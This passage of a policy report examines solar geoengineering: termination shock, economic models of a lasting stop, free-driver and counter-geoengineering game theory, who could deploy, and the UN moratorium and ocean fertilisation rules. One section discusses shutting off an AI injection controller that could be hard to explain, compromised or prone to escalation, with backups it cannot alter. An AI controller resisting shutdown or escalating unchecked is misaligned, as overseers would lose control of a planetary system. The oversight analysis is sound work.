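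Tang and Kemp also question whether governments would act sensibly in a lesser crisis. They cite an analysis which found that three billion extra doses of Covid vaccine would bring benefits of $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low. They accept that a lasting stop would probably take a global calamity, striking a programme that masks a lot of warming. Like Parker and Irvine, they expect a programme with good backups to survive local disasters, and both pairs agree that backups would not help if every capable country collapsed. The two pairs disagree about how likely such a calamity is and how large a programme desperate governments would build.

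Experts remain publicly divided over geoengineering, so trusting them does not settle the question. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering assessing risks in the era of planetary security* (2025) lists termination shock among three global catastrophic risks from geoengineering. In June, Robock (2026), in *‘Termination shock’*, shared with other researchers a newspaper warning in which four prominent climate scientists, Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, asked readers to trust their expertise on geoengineering's "planetary risks". Three months later, another leading scientist argued that the world should treat geoengineering as a serious option (Frontiers, *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

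### What a lasting stop would cost

Economists have tried to weigh the shock against the benefits of the cooling. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a running programme has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending for good each year. With no programme to observe, nobody can measure that number, but it shows how a small yearly risk builds up:

chance of a stop within n years = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives about 22 per cent over 50 years and 39 per cent over 100. They then assume that a stop permanently reduces the economy's productivity, by an amount that depends on the masked warming, M, in degrees:

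share of productivity lost = 1 − e^(−0.0498 × M^2.5)

In the main scenario, a country especially vulnerable to heat starts injecting when warming reaches 2 °C, or pushes others into doing so, and the programme then holds the temperature there.

| Carbon dioxide | Warming without aerosol | Masked warming | Productivity lost in a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ppm | 2.0 °C | 0 °C | 0% |
| 600 ppm | 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 1.0% |
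| 700 ppm | 3.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 5.4% |
| 800 ppm | 3.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 12.5% |

The programme masking 0.8 °C would lose about 2.8 per cent. Renewed warming would cause further damage in every case. Hartzmark and Shue chose the 12.5 per cent figure themselves and consider it pessimistic, but they stress that the true figure is highly uncertain.

Even with these losses, people in the model are better off with geoengineering than without it, because cooling prevents damage for decades before much masked warming builds up. Valued today, the gain is small, at 0.015 per cent of consumption, partly because cheap clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before anybody needs the aerosols. Valued when deployment begins, with neither breakthrough yet available, the gain is 0.19 per cent.

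The result reverses if the programme has a 4 per cent chance of stopping each year (an expected lifetime of 25 years) and stops cause larger losses at moderate concentrations. Geoengineering then leaves people worse off by 0.006 per cent seen from today and 0.073 per cent at deployment. The result also reverses in the main scenario if carbon dioxide passes 831 ppm before either breakthrough, because a stop would then bring back so much warming. The model leaves out any harm the aerosols do while the programme is running, which favours geoengineering, but it also rules out restarting after a stop, which counts against it.

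Hartzmark and Shue also show that an orderly exit would be slow. They assume that a breakthrough in carbon removal would let the world remove at most 1.92 ppm of carbon dioxide a year. In the example, carbon dioxide would have to fall from 560 to 440 ppm before warming could be held to 1.5 °C without masking. That would take about 62 years even with no new emissions. If the chance of a sudden stop is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one during that time is about 27 per cent.

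Estrada and colleagues reach a much darker conclusion, because in their model the damage depends on how fast the planet warms as well as how far. They take 0.015 °C a year as a safe rate and express the fastest warming so far as a multiple of it, r. The chance of catastrophic damage is then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(r − 8)))

The curve is very steep. If the 0.8 °C returned evenly over eight years, r would be 6.7 and the chance about 6 per cent. Over five years, r would be 10.7 and the chance more than 99 per cent. Nobody knows whether the real climate has such a threshold, or where it would be, and Estrada and colleagues call their numbers illustrative. The economist Gernot Wagner, who did not work on the study, still thinks counting the speed of warming is a real advance. He told Luhn, in *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, that geoengineering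 "is riskier than it looks at first glance".

Estrada and colleagues find that if the world never cuts emissions, a large programme reduces expected damage only when its yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5 per cent. Spreading the return of the masked warming over 20 years raises that limit to 4.5 per cent. Expected damage is highest when the yearly chance of failure is about 3 per cent, because programmes that are more likely to fail tend to fail early, while they are masking little warming. If the world cuts emissions soon after deployment, the programme does more good than harm in most of the cases they tried, unless the masked warming returns in under five years.

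They also point out that governments would probably turn to aerosols because they had failed to cooperate on emissions, yet a safe programme needs the same kind of cooperation for longer. This is a good reason to doubt any very low estimate of the chance of failure. It does not prove that the chance would be high, because a few capable countries could keep the aircraft flying, whereas cutting emissions takes nearly all countries.

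The two economic models therefore differ mainly in how much warming they expect a programme to mask and in how they count the damage from rapid warming. Neither tests Parker and Irvine's buffer, because both make every stop permanent. Their yearly hazard is best read as a product:

chance of a lasting stop = chance of an interruption × chance that nobody restarts in time

Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of being interrupted each year, and operators restart it after three out of four interruptions. The chance of a lasting stop is then 0.5 per cent a year. Better backups could halve that chance even if interruptions remained just as frequent. In the disasters that worry Tang and Kemp, though, the chance that nobody restarts the system is close to 100 per cent.

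### Switching off the controller while the aircraft keep flying

An AI controller could cause more interruptions. Tang and Kemp think a reinforcement-learning system might one day manage aerosol injections, and they warn that its decisions could be hard to explain and its software vulnerable to attack, perhaps by a former employee. Officials might need to switch it off at short notice. But the controller only calculates how much to inject. Pilots and ground crews deliver the aerosol, and they can continue without the controller if they have a schedule to follow.

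That fallback schedule would list the tonnes to inject at each site every month. The political body in charge would have to approve it in advance, and the operator would have to keep it where the AI could not alter it. It should not simply repeat the AI's latest orders, because those orders may be why the AI was switched off. A fixed schedule would work well enough for a while, since even with the very high emissions in the 2017 simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, constant injections would let temperatures rise by only about 0.06 °C a year. The main exception is a large volcanic eruption, after which operators might have to cut injections within weeks and perhaps raise them in the other hemisphere. People would therefore need the training and authority to change the schedule by hand.

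Backup operators would need their own aircraft, crews, airfields and sulphur, and they would have to be ready within months. They should not share a controller or suppliers with the main operator, because one fault could then ground both fleets. Governments would also have to agree beforehand who takes over, since two fleets taking over at once would cool the planet too much. There may be few candidates. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the global temperature. If cost is what keeps them out, it would also keep out some potential backup operators.

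A planned ramp-down would need money and political support long after people had decided to end the programme. In the 0.8 °C example, operators would reduce the cooling by 0.02 °C a year for 40 years. Emissions would have to be close to zero by then, or they would add to the warming from the ramp-down. People should be able to follow the plan without the AI that drew it up.

The buffer lets officials switch off a suspect controller on the first day and spend weeks finding the fault while the fallback schedule runs. If the flights fail as well, only about 8 per cent of the aerosol disappears in the first month, and measurements of the layer could reveal the loss before temperatures rise noticeably.

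An AI-run programme should have separate controls for the AI and the aerosol injections. Officials should be able to shut down the AI immediately, without waiting for an international agreement. A decision to end the injections should start a phase-out lasting decades, unless the programme is masking only a few tenths of a degree of warming.

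## Acting alone and who could afford it

Governments can phase out a programme in an orderly way only if they control it, and most would not control one started by a free driver, a country acting alone. The theory behind this worry is simple and fairly convincing, but it assumes that many countries could act alone. The evidence on aircraft, airbases and great-power politics suggests that several could start a small programme, but very few could sustain a large one against opposition.

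### The country that wants the most cooling

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, gave the free driver a formal model. Each country prefers a certain amount of cooling. Cooling costs nothing, any country can add to it, and no country can take it away. The world therefore gets whatever the keenest country wants:

cooling delivered = the largest amount that any country prefers

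Suppose three countries want 0.5, 1 and 2 °C of cooling. The free driver delivers 2 °C. One way to score this outcome is to square the gap between what each country wanted and what it got, then add the squares. Weitzman instead made losses proportional to the gap and counted too much cooling as three times as bad as too little, so each excess degree adds 0.75 to a country's loss and each missing degree adds 0.25.

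| Cooling | How the world gets there | Squared losses | Weitzman's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | Free driver | 3.25 | 1.88 |
| 1.17 °C | Average of the three wishes | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 °C | Simple majority vote | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 °C | Weitzman's voting rule | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 °C | No programme | 5.25 | 0.88 |

The free driver does badly on both measures. With squared losses, 2 °C of cooling is still better than none, but with Weitzman's losses it is more than twice as bad as no cooling. Whether a free driver is worse than no programme depends on how much more people fear too much cooling than too little, which we can't learn from a climate model.

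Weitzman proposed a world assembly in which raising the amount of cooling would take three quarters of the votes and lowering it would take one quarter. If each country in the example has one vote, all three approve the first 0.5 °C, but only two approve going to 1 °C, which is not enough. If cooling began at 2 °C, the most cautious country could lower it to 0.5 °C with its single vote. On Weitzman's measure, 0.5 °C also has the smallest total loss. He proved that the vote always produces the amount with the smallest total loss when the majority needed to raise cooling equals the weight his measure gives to too much cooling.

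He suggested weighting votes by population, which can change the result. If the three countries have 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the people, the assembly settles on 1 °C, because 90 per cent would approve going that far and only 60 per cent would approve going further.

The rule also gives no country a reason to exaggerate. If the assembly averaged countries' requests, the country that wants 2 °C could ask for 4.5 °C and get 2 °C. An AI that set its target by averaging governments' requests would be just as easy to manipulate.

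Weitzman himself called his voting proposal naive, because countries have rarely agreed to be bound by an international vote. His model also leaves out time, so it doesn't capture the risk that a quarter of the votes could end a large programme overnight and cause a termination shock. To avoid this, a vote to reduce the cooling would have to start a slow ramp-down.

### Mistakes by well-meaning governments

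A country may also act alone through an honest mistake, even if every country wants the same thing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose a programme would do more harm than good, and ten governments study it separately. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile:

chance that at least one acts = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

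Suppose each government is right 95 per cent of the time, but any of them can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If a government could act only when another had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken programme would fall to about 9 per cent. Requiring two others to agree would reduce it to about 1 per cent. The risk also depends on how many governments are able to act. If there are only two, and each can act without the other's agreement, the chance that at least one acts by mistake is about 10 per cent.

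These figures assume that the governments make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same AI model to assess the programme, they might all make the same mistake. The chance that any government acted would then fall towards 5 per cent, but if one did, nobody would object, and a second government's agreement would be very weak evidence that the first was right.

### When other countries push back

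In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues tested free driving in a laboratory game. The players preferred different amounts of a shared intervention, and any of them could add to it. As the theory predicts, they produced too much, and the group lost out overall. When players could also cancel each other's efforts, losses were heavy and payoffs became very unequal, and larger groups did worse than pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the temptation is real, but weaker evidence about governments, which can bargain for years and threaten each other over other matters.

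Cancelling someone else's cooling by deliberately warming the planet is known as counter-geoengineering. Weitzman assumed that it would be too difficult. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, drops that assumption and divides the world into a hot side and a cold side. Each side's loss is:

loss = (preferred temperature − actual temperature)² + z × (own effort² + other side's effort²)

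The formula shows how a dispute could escalate. In it, z is how risky people believe geoengineering to be, and negative numbers mean cooling. In Lehmann's example, z is 1, the hot side wants the planet 2 °C cooler, and the cold side wants it 1 °C warmer.

| What happens | Hot side does | Cold side does | Temperature change | Hot side's loss | Cold side's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
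| The hot side acts alone | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The cold side replies | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Neither can gain by changing again | −1.67 | +1.33 | −0.33 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| They agree on that temperature | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.33 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Each reply makes sense for the side that makes it, yet both sides end up much worse off than if nobody had acted. By agreeing, they could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the effort. Joshua Horton, a policy researcher at Harvard, had made a similar argument in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011). Countries with conflicting aims would undo each other's work, so even a country that could act alone has reason to find partners. He called this the logic of multilateralism.

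The argument is good, but the cooperation it predicts is reluctant on the cold side, which would be better off with no programme and agrees to one only because a fight would be worse.

The agreement also has to last. In the example, each side keeps to the agreement if it gives the next round's losses at least a fifth of the weight of this round's. If people believed geoengineering was ten times as risky, that minimum would rise to nearly a third, because both sides would fight less hard if the agreement collapsed, and so each would have less to fear from breaking it. Lehmann also assumes that each side notices when the other cheats, and points out that the incentives would be radically different if cheating went unnoticed.

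De Bolle and Kolemen (2024) calculate in *Counter-Geoengineering* that Russia could cancel the cooling from the first few years of a moderate sulphur-injection programme by letting about a quarter of its natural gas leak, because methane is a powerful greenhouse gas. The programme they consider injects 35,000 tonnes of sulphur in its first year and increases the annual amount by another 35,000 tonnes each year. After a decade it would exert a forcing of about −0.28 watts per square metre. Russia might have a motive to counter it, since warming opens Arctic shipping routes and, according to one projection, would prevent 89 temperature-related deaths per 100,000 Russians by the end of the century.

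De Bolle and Kolemen call releasing methane cheap, which is doubtful if Russia could otherwise sell the gas. They accept that the other side could respond with a larger aerosol programme, which would have more side effects. Methane stays in the air for about a decade, so the extra warming would outlast the dispute. If the aerosol flights then stopped, the sudden warming would be greater.

Countries may not split as evenly as they do in Lehmann's model. *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) finds that most countries would gain economically from SRM and only a few would lose, with the poorest tending to gain most, although emissions would rise. That should mean less opposition, but one powerful country that loses could be enough to start a contest.

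Automated controllers could make such a contest worse. Suppose each side runs a controller like the one Kravitz and colleagues tested in 2017, with targets 1 °C apart and equal power to warm or cool. The temperature would settle halfway between the targets, so each controller would measure an error of 0.5 °C every year, and its running total of errors would keep growing. With the 2017 gains, each side would be cancelling about 0.7 °C of the other's effect after ten years, with no change in the temperature. Lehmann's governments stop escalating because they weigh the risk of their actions, but a controller that responds only to temperature errors would keep escalating until it reached a preset limit.

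Countries that cooperate on geoengineering may want to keep others out, whereas with emissions cuts the difficulty is getting countries to join. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira found that the best coalition for its members is the smallest one powerful enough to deploy. In the three-country example, the two that want 1 and 2 °C could agree on the average, 1.5 °C. Letting in the third would lower the average to 1.17 °C, so they would rather leave it out.

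### The bill and the aircraft

Cost estimates vary mainly with the amount of cooling. De Bolle and Kolemen cite a 2018 estimate by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner of $3.5 billion before the first flight and $2.25 billion a year in the early years. Weitzman used about $8 billion a year. Smith later estimated that a full-scale programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. At that rate, the 0.8 °C programme in the previous section would cost about $14 billion a year, which is less than 2 per cent of what the United States spent on defence in 2023 but about 13 per cent of what Russia spent.

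Sources disagree on whether this puts geoengineering within reach of many countries. The European Corporate Governance Institute's *Cooling the planet on credit* argues that many countries could afford it and that any one of them could act alone. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith says the up-front spending alone would limit even a smaller programme, confined to the poles, to the largest economies. The finding on rogue players that the Salata Institute reported is consistent with his view.

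Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) make a detailed case for that view in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* Their case depends much more on aircraft and power than on money. They ask who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 without substantial help and against strong opposition, an extreme scenario that they do not recommend. It would take 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist.

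By one estimate, ten countries could develop a fleet of geoengineering aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. That number may be too high, because the same source lists leading manufacturers of both airframes and engines in only five of them (the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany). The flights would also need secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, and Germany has none. A rich individual could not easily acquire a fleet without a government's help, because aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the aircraft without official support.

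Balloons might replace the aircraft. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner examined whether environmental activists and other private groups could cool the planet with large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. They consider it technically feasible but unlikely. The political scientist David Victor, in MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare*, expects that new laws would stop most people in North America and Europe from taking part, and sees state-backed efforts elsewhere as the more realistic risk. Start-ups have already released small amounts of reflective material, but far less than a global programme would need.

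### Starting a programme and keeping it going

Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could keep a large programme going if other countries seriously wanted to stop it. Their example is India. It could probably build the fleet of aircraft, but its drug industry relies on ingredients from China, its armed forces rely on Russian spare parts, and its digital networks are open to attack. If Washington and Beijing both objected, they could inflict losses on India far greater than the price of the flights.

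They test the idea on three Cold War disputes. When both superpowers wanted research in Antarctica, it went ahead, and countries that had resisted the terms gave in. When both opposed atmospheric nuclear tests, the tests eventually stopped. The superpowers disagreed about an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment, but the United States went ahead in 1963 anyway, and the two never fully settled the question.

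Three cases that the researchers chose themselves cannot prove much, and the nuclear one is less reassuring than they suggest. The superpowers signed the test ban in 1963, but France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. American technical assistance probably helped persuade both to stop. So a country weaker than either superpower could defy both for more than a decade.

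France resisted the test ban for eleven years. A delay that long could make an aerosol programme much harder to end. By Parker and Irvine's reasoning, a sudden stop is tolerable while a programme masks no more than about 0.4 °C of warming. The programme that Horton and colleagues describe would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C a decade, so it would pass that point after about eight years. After that, countries that forced it to stop suddenly would suffer rapid warming themselves, so they would have to take the programme over or let it wind down slowly.

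Starting small would be much easier. Horton and colleagues say that all ten countries could begin a programme large enough to affect the whole stratosphere, yet small enough for its operator to claim that it caused no significant harm abroad. The superpowers might not think it worth a confrontation. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* describes another option, a programme over the Arctic and Antarctic that could use modified aircraft flying at lower altitudes. Either programme could change the politics of geoengineering before anyone had shown that it could be sustained.

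Governments may also act for reasons that have little to do with temperature. Lazard sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme could advertise a country's power, which would make large deployments more likely. A government seeking prestige might continue past the point where Weitzman's free driver would stop because it had the climate it wanted.

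The free-driver model is therefore most convincing for the first few years of a small programme. It describes a large programme well only if the United States or China is the free driver, or if neither country cares enough to intervene.

### Which barriers AI would lower

AI could replace some of the specialists that a country now needs to plan a programme. The *SAI Research Roadmap*, from the non-profit Reflective, allows three to six months for a study of the sulphur supply chain, six to nine months for a feasibility study of new aircraft, and one to two years for building fast imitations of climate models. A capable AI could plausibly shorten all three. The controllers are already public and simple.

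Other work has to wait on processes in the atmosphere. Reflective allows three to five years for an outdoor experiment on how the particles form and grow, and four to six years for a worldwide campaign to measure the composition of the stratosphere. The three phases of research before any cooling begins would take 10 to 22 years if done one after another, and would cost about $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion. A reckless government could skip the experiments, and may be more inclined to if an AI has given it a detailed and confident plan.

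AI would help less with the aircraft. It might help engineers design a high-altitude engine, but a factory would still have to build hundreds of them and pilots would have to test them. AI would help least against pressure from the other great powers, because a better injection plan would not stop China from cutting off India's drug ingredients.

AI is likely to increase the number of governments that can plan a geoengineering programme much more than the number that can sustain one. Governments that want to prevent unilateral action should therefore watch for aircraft, engines and airbases more than for software. Before an AI-run programme makes its first flight, its sponsors should get the agreement of the states that could counter it. The controller should have a fixed limit on injections. If another country starts deliberately warming the planet, the controller should hold injections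 steady and leave the dispute to people.

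## The UN moratorium on geoengineering and the ocean fertilisation rules

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that now has 196 members, adopted a non-binding decision to hold off on geoengineering, which is widely called a moratorium. The United States, one of the two countries that could probably sustain a large aerosol programme against opposition, signed the treaty in 1993 but never ratified it. Similar rules restrict ocean fertilisation, the practice of adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Ships have tested those rules twice, so the rules are better evidence of how a pause works in practice.

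### One sentence from 2010

The moratorium is a single sentence, paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* prints in full. Governments are to "ensure" that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until certain conditions are met. But the sentence is part of a list of guidance that the parties only "invite" governments to consider, according to their national circumstances, so a government that considered the guidance and then ignored it would arguably have done everything the parties asked.

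| Question | Answer in the 2010 decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is suspended? | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | How large or likely the effect must be |
| Which research may continue? | Small studies in a controlled setting, if they are needed for specific data and someone assesses the environmental impact first | Whether the open air can be a controlled setting |
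| What would end the suspension? | An adequate scientific basis, proper consideration of the risks and, on the usual reading, effective global controls | Who decides that these exist |
| Who checks? | Nobody | How anyone would learn of a breach |

Readers of the decision disagree about whether it covers small outdoor experiments. ETC Group (2010), a campaign organisation that had pressed for the decision, treats it as a ban with one narrow exception, which lets computer modelling continue. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), concludes from the phrase about affecting biodiversity that the decision generally does not cover the smallest experiments. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes the decision more mildly, as discouraging large-scale geoengineering.

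Suppose a team wants to release a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide from a balloon to measure how the particles form. Under the German reading, the team may go ahead because so little sulphur could not affect any plant or animal. The team would have to meet every condition of the exception under the campaigners' reading, including that the experiment take place in a controlled setting, which would be hard to show for the open sky. The German reading fits the text better, because a footnote defines geoengineering as technology used "on a large scale". But the delegates meant to keep that definition only until there was a more precise one.

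The vague wording helped delegates agree. A small group of them worked out the text in long late-night sessions, and the chair called it "a highly delicate compromise", according to Third World Network. Two researchers at Japan's electric power research institute later argued that the delegates had been poorly informed and hasty. ETC Group rejected the charge, though it accepted that the subject was new to diplomats. The footnote also exempts the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air, which disappointed some delegations. Nobody had an aerosol programme to protect at the time, but several governments and oil companies were already investing in carbon capture.

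### What later meetings added

In 2012 the parties reaffirmed the decision and noted that no geoengineering method yet met basic standards of effectiveness, safety and affordability. They also noted the lack of effective global controls and of any common understanding of which treaty or body should house them. In 2010 they had already suggested that their own convention might not be the best place. Lifting the moratorium therefore depends partly on global rules that no organisation has been told to write.

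The parties also asked governments to report what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision. After requests in 2013 and 2015, the secretariat had received submissions from five governments: Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia. In 2016 the parties noted that very few had responded and invited the others to do so, according to the text on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. Most governments probably had nothing to report, and a missing report does not prove a breach, but with submissions from fewer than 3 per cent of the parties, the reporting system could not reveal one.

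The parties took up geoengineering again in November 2024 at their meeting in Cali, Colombia. ETC Group (2024) reported that Pacific island states, led by Fiji, pressed for a stronger statement because they were worried by the growing number of outdoor experiments. The parties reaffirmed by consensus both the 2010 decision and an earlier one on ocean fertilisation. According to the same organisation's longer account, they also urged one another to ensure that both are carried out. In UN drafting, "urges" is much stronger than "invites", but it still creates no legal duty, and the parties set up no inspections or penalties.

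Governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) highlights scientific topics that include synthetic biology, invasive species and protected areas, but not geoengineering. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) leads with the arguments over money and the finding that countries will miss their 2030 nature targets unless they speed up. A preparatory draft on climate change from the Convention on Biological Diversity cites the 2024 decision among those it builds on. None of this suggests that governments lifted or tightened the moratorium, so the 2024 wording is the best guide to where it stands.

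### Stricter rules for the sea

The parties to the biodiversity convention addressed ocean fertilisation in 2008, two years before they addressed geoengineering as a whole. In the 2008 decision, quoted in ETC Group's 2024 briefing, they "request" one another to ensure that no fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis and an effective global control system. This request is firmer than the invitation they issued in 2010. They exempted small studies, but only in coastal waters. Many oceanographers thought this restriction made little sense, because the places where a lack of iron holds back algae are mostly far out at sea.

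The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it, regulate dumping at sea. Both treaties are binding, and the United States belongs to the older one. Neither was written with fertilisation in mind, so in October 2008 their members decided how the existing definition of dumping applied to it. Under that definition, putting material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping if the purpose is compatible with the treaty's aims. The members resolved that legitimate scientific research is compatible and that all other ocean fertilisation is not. The resolution is not binding, but it sets out how governments should interpret the treaties.

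In 2010 they adopted an assessment framework for deciding what counts as legitimate research. It has two stages:

- The government first asks whether the proposal is really science. The project must address a question that would add to knowledge, go through peer review and commit to publishing its results. Nobody may make money directly from the experiment, and commercial interests may not influence its design.
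- If the proposal passes, the government examines the site, what the added material would do there, how serious the harm could be and how the team would monitor and limit it. Countries whose waters might be affected have to be consulted.

This is far more useful to an official than the phrase "small scale". It also catches a company that calls a commercial project research.

In October 2013 the members of the Protocol agreed on amendments that would make these rules legally binding. Governments would have to ban any marine geoengineering technique on a list attached to the treaty, unless its listing allows permits. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and it can be permitted only for research. Members can add other techniques without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. In 2023 they said they were considering four more, including marine cloud brightening. Campaigners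 are still pressing them on the subject, and the HOME Alliance (2026), a network that opposes geoengineering, published a briefing on marine methods for November's climate conference in Antalya.

The amendments take effect only after two thirds of the Protocol's members have formally accepted them, and then bind only those members. By 2025 about half a dozen of more than fifty members had done so. The amendments are the best-designed rules on any form of geoengineering, but they were still not in force more than a decade after governments agreed on the wording. Governments had little reason to hurry, since hardly anybody was fertilising the ocean.

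### LOHAFEX and Haida Gwaii

In January 2009 German and Indian scientists sailed from Cape Town on the research ship Polarstern for an experiment called LOHAFEX, which would fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean with several tonnes of iron. Campaigners objected that it broke the biodiversity convention's 2008 decision because the site was far from the coast. Germany's environment ministry agreed. The country's research ministry, which funds the institute that ran the ship, told the scientists to wait while outside experts reviewed the plans, then let them go ahead about two weeks later.

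Both sides had a case, because the experiment did not fit the exception for coastal waters but looked like the legitimate research that the London members had accepted three months before. The members' assessment framework did not exist yet, so the German government had to improvise a review with the ship already at sea. The ministry that was paying for the work made the final decision. Still, Germany took a non-binding decision seriously enough to halt an expensive voyage.

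The experiment also produced a useful result that a laboratory tank could not have. The algae grew, but small crustaceans ate most of them, and very little extra carbon sank into the deep ocean. This weakened the case for fertilisation in that kind of water.

In July 2012 a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett spread around 100 tonnes of iron sulphate from a fishing boat off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago on Canada's Pacific coast. Russ George, an American businessman whose earlier fertilisation venture had collapsed, advised the company. The villagers had voted to pay for the project, hoping for more salmon and for carbon credits to sell. No outside body had approved it under the London rules.

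Most of the world learned of the release three months later, from campaigners and a British newspaper. Satellites had recorded a large bloom of algae, but the images couldn't show whether anyone had caused it. The London members expressed grave concern, and Canadian investigators searched the company's offices in 2013. Prosecutors are not known to have charged anybody. Salmon catches were high the following year, but the project had no proper comparison to show whether the iron was responsible.

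The two cases support the common complaint that moratoria restrain people who were already inclined to follow rules. Scientists ran about a dozen iron experiments from 1993 through LOHAFEX, then none for more than a decade. The rules were probably not the only reason, because the results had been disappointing and money was short. The company off Haida Gwaii released several times more iron than any of the scientists had, but no wave of imitators followed. A business that sells carbon credits needs buyers and investors, and most of them avoid an activity that governments have condemned. This pressure would be much weaker against a government that wanted cooling for itself.

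### Two failed resolutions and a treaty on hostile use

If the moratorium is to end when the science is adequate, somebody has to assess the science. Switzerland has twice tried to start this process at the UN Environment Assembly, where governments meet every two years to set the UN's environmental agenda. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of geoengineering and its governance, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 it asked only for an expert group on SRM. *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (McLaren, 2024) describes this proposal as the most controversial of more than twenty draft resolutions. Several African, Pacific and Latin American countries feared that an expert group would make the technology respectable, and they wanted language against its use, which other countries would not accept.

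Lazard records that neither resolution was adopted. The Assembly works by consensus, and Switzerland withdrew both resolutions when it could not get that consensus. The outcome is hard to interpret because neither was voted down. Some governments wanted fewer restrictions and others wanted more, and between them they blocked a panel whose only power would have been to write a report. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are therefore no closer to being met.

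An older treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 (ENMOD), is binding and includes the United States, Russia and China. It followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes in Vietnam by seeding clouds. Its members may not use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season.

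An aerosol programme would easily pass both thresholds. But ENMOD forbids only military or other hostile use and expressly protects peaceful use. A government that cooled the planet to help its farmers would not breach it, even if the rains then failed in a neighbouring country. Deliberately leaking methane to cancel a rival's cooling, as de Bolle and Kolemen imagine Russia doing, would be easier to call hostile. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

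A rule about hostility would also be awkward to apply to an AI. If a controller shifted the tropical rains because its thermometers were wrong or someone had chosen its weights badly, it could cause severe harm that nobody intended. A rule for AI-run programmes would have to depend on what the system does and who is responsible for supervising it.

### Whether precaution means research or non-use

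Some of the moratorium's supporters now want to replace it with something stricter. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign academics launched with an open letter in January 2022, asks governments not to fund the technology's development, to ban outdoor experiments and to refuse patents. It also opposes deployment and any support from international institutions. The campaigners argue that the current international system cannot govern a planetary programme fairly or effectively. On this view, better models would not help because the main obstacle is political.

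In November 2026 Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor in Amsterdam, and colleagues published a legal argument for the same conclusion. It goes roughly as follows, in the summary in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026):

1. States have a duty of due diligence towards the environment, and recent opinions of international courts confirm that precaution is part of it.
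2. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. For SRM, nobody can obtain that evidence safely, because any programme large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was supposed to measure.
4. States should therefore commit themselves to no development, no outdoor experiments and no deployment, while leaving ordinary climate research alone.

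Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues direct this partly at a working paper that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in May. By their account, UNEP found that SRM is not a viable response to climate change at present, but called continued research under globally coordinated oversight prudent. They think this gets precaution backwards. They also object to the idea that helping to oversee research can replace the power to decide whether it happens.

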